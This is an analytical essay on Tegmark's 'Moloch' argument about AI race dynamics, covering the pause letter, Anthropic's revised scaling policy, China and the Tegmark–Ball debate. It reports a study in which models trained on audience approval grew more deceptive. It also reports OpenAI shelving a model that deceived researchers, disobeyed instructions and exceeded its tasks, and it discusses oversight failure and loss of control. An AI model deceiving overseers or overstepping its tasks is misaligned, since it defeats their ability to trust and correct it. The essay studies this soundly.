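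Their two remedies fit Tegmark's politics well. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its goal leaves out, which they admit is hard. The other is to let people keep revising the goal. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions and doesn't interfere with their ability to revise. Tegmark told Fridman that profit-seeking worked well while companies were too small to capture their regulators, which amounts to the second condition. He also said people have to pause occasionally and ask why they are doing what they do. On this reading, a six-month pause is a chance to correct the goal, and it would be useful even if there were only one AI company.

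El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something similar on real language models. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task a model produced two drafts, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning drafts. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content in the output. The figures for text feedback are:

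| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | False content before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also rose for both models, so Llama's social media posts were the only exception among ten comparisons. The increases occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stick to the truth. In one case, a story about a bombing reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote 80. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

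El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the second from Llama trained with it. The training that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures come from two different models. Most of the absolute changes are also small, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest without winning noticeably more often.

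Despite the title, the experiment is mostly about the second meaning of Moloch. The competing drafts came from the same model, and no company was under pressure from a rival. The models went wrong because audience approval did not measure truth.

The two mechanisms can operate separately. A monopoly can pursue profit until it ruins everything else, and competing fishing crews can empty the sea even when they know exactly what they want. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Merging all the AI companies would end the race but leave the merged company chasing profit. Persuading one company to adopt a better goal would still leave it racing the rest.

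### Is Moloch just capitalism?

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan accuses Tegmark of refusing to discuss capitalism in the interview, and of explaining competition between capitalist firms with folklore rather than political economy or even mainstream economics. Carrigan concedes that Tegmark sometimes uses Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition, but thinks that at other times Tegmark uses it mystically, to explain away destructive human motives.

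Tegmark, who studied economics as an undergraduate, does talk about capitalism, contrary to the charge that he refuses to. In the Daily Kos transcript, he says the Moloch he has been talking about is "exactly the capitalist Moloch" and that the economy has optimised for profit alone. He adds that anyone worried about late-stage capitalism should worry about superintelligence because the villain is the same. He also names shareholders and captured regulators as parts of the problem.

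"Capitalism" is also too narrow a name for the trap. Alexander considered the word and decided that it "doesn't quite fit". A military arms race has the same structure, even though it has no shareholders.

Carrigan's argument about motives is stronger. When Tegmark discusses social media, he says people blame each other when they should blame Moloch and the algorithms. But executives chose those algorithms, boards approved of the profits, and legislators left the rules as they were. Each had reasons, but anyone who wants to change the outcome needs to know which of them to pressure, and blaming Moloch doesn't help identify them.

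### "Only I can do it safely"

In October 2025, Tegmark described a different motive. He said he had known the chief executives of the big AI companies privately for years, and that they usually told him superintelligence was more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely", according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. This is his own account of private conversations, and he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence at the time.

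If he is right, though, shareholders matter less than he suggested in 2023. An executive who believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that only he can build it safely would keep going even without pressure from investors, because he thinks a rival's victory would endanger the world. At most one executive who believes this can be right. An executive trapped by investor pressure should welcome a rule that stops everyone, but one who thinks superintelligence is inevitable may expect such a rule to fail and prefer one that stops only his rivals.

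The same person could have both motives, and they are hard to tell apart in public statements. A leader who says "We can't stop while our rivals continue" could be talking about market share or about whose AI will be safest.

### Has any company paused alone?

When the six months were up, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster since the letter. The two-company game predicts this, but it would also happen if the companies didn't believe in the danger. The behavior of a company that says it believes in the danger is a better test of the game.

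Anthropic came closest to promising to pause alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to stop developing and deploying stronger models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, the company released a new version without that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

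The reason Anthropic gave closely resembles the argument in Tegmark's interview. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. Anthropic also makes a milder form of the "only I can do it safely" argument, saying that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

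Competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic (2026) gave. It also said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need were beyond any single company, and it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". A company that had made its progress depend on such safeguards could have had to pause indefinitely.

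The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a commitment it couldn't back out of. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The revision is therefore good evidence that a safety-minded company believes it can't stop alone, but not that it tried to stop and failed. A company that would rather keep going also has an obvious reason to believe that it can't stop alone.

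The biggest change may be in who moves first. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and relax them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose the two companies in the game play repeatedly, each copying the other's last move. They will then keep doing whatever they both did first, whether that was pausing or racing, and if they race, each can truthfully say that it is only responding to the other. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that blames a collective action problem should be campaigning harder for regulation.

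Cheaper precautions have fared better. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters it introduced in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons, whose cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. In the game, a company sacrifices nothing by taking a precaution that costs less than skipping it would. Moloch is an obstacle only when safety is expensive, as a long pause would be.

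In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model without waiting for its rivals. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

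This is real evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution, because the launch was due within weeks and the model was supposed to be a major improvement. But customers don't want software that deceives them and ignores instructions, so caution also made commercial sense. The sacrifice was also limited, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

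## Can anyone win a race to superintelligence?

OpenAI lost little by holding back one model. A company that let a rival build superintelligence first would lose far more if being first were a prize, but Tegmark thinks it isn't. In his *Time* essay, he writes that the contest is probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'".

In the Fridman interview, Tegmark put conditions on this claim that are missing from the slogan. In the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says he is very confident that the heads of Google and OpenAI would lose control of an AGI if they built it very soon, as a black box that nobody understands. He also says that people can solve the problem if they take longer. His claim therefore applies to a company that builds AGI before there is a way to control it, and a company that waited until there was one could still win.

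Tegmark set out the argument more fully in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He criticises the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly and blocks its adversaries' access to chips. Tegmark argues that an American sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

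Tegmark gives two technical reasons for expecting AGI to arrive before anyone can control it. Companies mostly train language models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI will probably be a hybrid that connects a language model to memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that any company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real one would publish it so that a rival who won the race could keep control.

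That last inference is hasty, because a company with a reliable method of control might well keep it secret. Sharing it would remove a rival's main reason for caution. But the challenge is fair, since a government can't rely on a plan it hasn't seen.

### What would people lose?

Tegmark asked Fridman's listeners to imagine Neanderthals with advanced biotechnology who decide to create *Homo sapiens*. One elder worries that the newcomers will outsmart them. The others call him a scaremonger, say the newcomers will surely keep their creators around, and point out how harmless the babies look. Tegmark compared GPT-4 to one of these babies.

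According to *The case for halting AI development*, a listener's notes on the interview, Tegmark also said that groups who were no longer needed have usually fared badly, and gave the example of horses after cars arrived. The notes give no human example. People who can withhold their labour have bargaining power, but they would lose it if machines did every job better and more cheaply. Horses never had votes or property, so the comparison is too gloomy in one respect. But votes and property protect people only while those in power respect them, and a ruler who doesn't need workers or soldiers has less reason to.

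Tegmark returned to this point in late 2025 in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, published in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He said that once superintelligence exists, nobody can earn a living and everyone depends on handouts from a government or a technology company.

This is a different kind of defeat from the one in the slogan. If the machine obeys its owner and puts everyone else out of work, the owner has won. The labour argument gives most people a reason to oppose the race, but only the prospect of losing control gives the leading company a reason to stop.

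### The game with a shared catastrophe

The idea of a suicide race does not fit easily with the Moloch argument. In the two-company game, each company races because it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if racing is suicide, a company that understands this has no reason to race when its rival doesn't.

A small change to the game shows how far the two ideas are compatible. Let q be the chance that whoever wins keeps control of the machine, and multiply every outcome that involves racing by q. Losing control then leaves both companies with nothing, including one that paused. Company A's payoffs are:

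| q | A races, B pauses | Both pause | Both race | A pauses, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.9, A still does better by racing whatever B does, so the trap remains. Below 0.75, racing alone is worse than a joint pause, and A would pause if it trusted B to do the same. But if B races, A does better by racing too at any q above zero, because 2.5q is more than q. Two companies that both understand the danger can therefore still race out of distrust rather than greed. They would need reassurance more than fines, which makes verification even more important than in the original game.

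When q = 0, A's choice makes no difference once B is racing. Tegmark ends his definition of a suicide race with a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", but staying out wins only if everyone else stays out too.

In the table, q is the same whether one company races or both do. Tegmark expects a two-way race to make both sides careless, which would lower q. Suppose the winner keeps control with probability 0.6 if it races alone but only 0.2 if both race. If B races, A now gets 0.5 by racing and 0.6 by pausing, so A should pause even though B won't. In general, A should pause against a racing rival when competition cuts q to less than 40% of its value in a one-sided race.

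The table also scores a catastrophe as zero, which treats extinction as no worse than going out of business. If a catastrophe scores −10 instead, racing alone beats a joint pause only when q is above about 0.93.

Much therefore depends on what the racers believe. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that Amodei had put the danger at 15 to 25%. If that is the chance of losing control, then q, the chance of keeping it, is between 0.75 and 0.85. With the payoff for catastrophe set at zero, racing alone is then at least as good as a joint pause. An executive with those beliefs is taking an appalling risk, but he isn't knowingly committing suicide. Moloch can explain why he races, and Tegmark's claim is that the executive's estimate of q is wrong.

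### "But China!"

Tegmark wrote that this was the loudest objection he heard to the pause. He answered in part that a six-month pause was too short to change who wins the geopolitical race.

Whether American companies could pause for six months and stay ahead of China depends on the size of their lead. If only they paused and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but all of a six-month one. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies were learning from American models, since a pause would leave them with less to copy. In his reply, Tegmark was therefore betting that the lead was comfortably longer than the pause, or that six months either way wouldn't matter much.

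In spring 2026, as President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the United States and China have such different goals for AI that it is hard to say they are in a race.

Tegmark also argues that Beijing shares the fear of losing control. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that China had jailed a scientist whose work on human biology it considered too risky, presumably He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies. In the debate with Ball, he added a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Communist Party. Musk said many of them looked glum. Tegmark said China brought in its first AI regulations about a month later. The story is second-hand, and the timing doesn't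 show that Musk's warning influenced the rules.

Better evidence comes from two Chinese academics who joined Tegmark on a panel that US senator Bernie Sanders convened in spring 2026. Pekingnology transcribed the discussion in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe and no practical method for doing so. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said it was inaccurate to describe the US and China as being in an AI race, and that the two countries could work together on safety. Both had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Tegmark's institute organised, as had the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

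These people are close to Chinese policy, but they don't decide it. Xue described a government trying to balance innovation and safety, updating its rules as it learns and avoiding heavy punishments except where the public is in clear danger. The measures he and Zeng listed cover personal data, cybersecurity, generative AI services and chatbots that children might get attached to. None of these measures limits how capable a model can be. They show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI companies, but not that it would stop one from building superintelligence.

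Tegmark confidently predicted in November 2024 that the US and Chinese governments would step in to ensure safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024). By the time of the panel, American politics had made that look harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the event by saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, and a *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Even so, Pekingnology cited a report that the White House and Beijing were considering putting AI on the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit.

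### From a pause to a prohibition

Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because competition was too intense.

In *The Hopium Wars* he proposed a policy that a country could adopt alone. Governments would encourage "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, and would ban any system whose maker couldn't show that it met national safety standards. He expected the US and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they had for drugs and aircraft, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow. Unlike a company, a government can restrain all the competitors in its territory. The plan fits the idea of a suicide race better than the pause letter did, because a country that believed q was close to zero would restrain its own companies without waiting for a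 treaty.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The statement would allow systems much stronger than GPT-4, as long as they fell short of superintelligence. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition has no end date, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. The statement also gives the public a veto, which the pause letter didn't, so the public could block development even if scientists were satisfied.

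On the longer timescale, Tegmark can no longer say that the delay is too short to matter, which was half of his answer to "But China!" He has to rely on the Chinese government's fear of losing control, or on persuading the US government that winning the race is worthless.

### The debate with Dean Ball

Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had reacted strongly against the statement. Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, asked each man for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Ball said his was "sub 1%, it's 0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said it was "definitely over 90%" that people would lose control if companies could still legally release superintelligence without prior approval.

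Shapira later gave Ball's figure as 0.1%, ten times too high. According to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction, Ball afterwards wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious. The two men were also answering different questions. Ball was estimating the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds such a system. Tegmark was assuming there would still be no regulation, and he said he was quite optimistic overall because he expected governments to act.

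Tegmark supported his figure with a calculation he had made with three MIT students. They studied recursive scalable oversight, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones step by step, and he said it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result is worrying, but it isn't the probability that every method fails. Ball's estimate was low mainly because he thought no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it would do.

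Shapira thought the two would agree on policy if they agreed on the probability of doom. That would narrow the gap, since Ball accepts that suing companies afterwards can't remedy the worst disasters. Ball had also changed his mind before. He opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, then supported a narrower one after OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that reasoning systems could make biological and cyber attacks easier. But several of his objections to a ban don't depend on how likely he thinks doom is.

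One objection to a ban is that a law has to define what it forbids. Ball imagined a future GPT-7 that solves long-standing mathematical problems, speeds up science and writes better code than any person. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous, but a ban on superintelligence might cover it. Tegmark answered that a law could work without defining superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, sort systems into risk classes as drug regulators do, and make companies prove to independent experts that their products are safe enough. He would be happy to start with a single requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government.

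Thalidomide was again his main example, but he wrongly said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The error weakened his own case, because the US drug regulator had refused to approve thalidomide at the time, and most of the victims, usually estimated at more than 10,000 worldwide, were born in countries that had allowed it.

Ball replied that aviation regulators check turbines, alloys and procedures against known standards rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and that nobody knows what the equivalent standards are for a general-purpose AI. He also expected a licensing body to pick up other goals, such as preventing job losses, and to become a weapon for industries that AI threatens. Tegmark admitted that he could see this "getting very political". The signatories' varied motives support Ball's point about other goals. By Tegmark's account, the retired admiral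 Mike Mullen signed because of loss of control, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders because of workers' dependence on handouts, and religious leaders because of human dignity.

Ball also worried about who would do the research. He argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it can be safe, and under a ban only an approved group could do that. The group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments. He fears a society in which a few people control the key technology, a protected middle class lives off its privileges, and everyone else has little power. He thinks licensing makes this more likely. Tegmark's closest reply was that society already confines dangerous virus research to special laboratories and requires prior approval. This shows that such limits are workable, but a laboratory that learns to control a virus doesn't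 gain power over the economy. Tegmark fears much the same society, but he expects the race to produce it.

Ball and Tegmark disagreed most about timing. Ball wanted standards to grow out of experience over the next decade or longer. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrives, Ball said, "maybe, yes". Tegmark thinks that would be too late, because nobody can regulate a machine that has already taken over.

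Ball called AI a national security priority and saw a big disadvantage in slowing down while others didn't. Tegmark replied that people were confusing two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it can control. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, and he said countries should stay out of it. It would be hard to enter only one of these races. An AI like Ball's GPT-7, which does most of a laboratory's research, would be a huge asset in the race for dominance, but it is also what Tegmark expects to set off an intelligence explosion.
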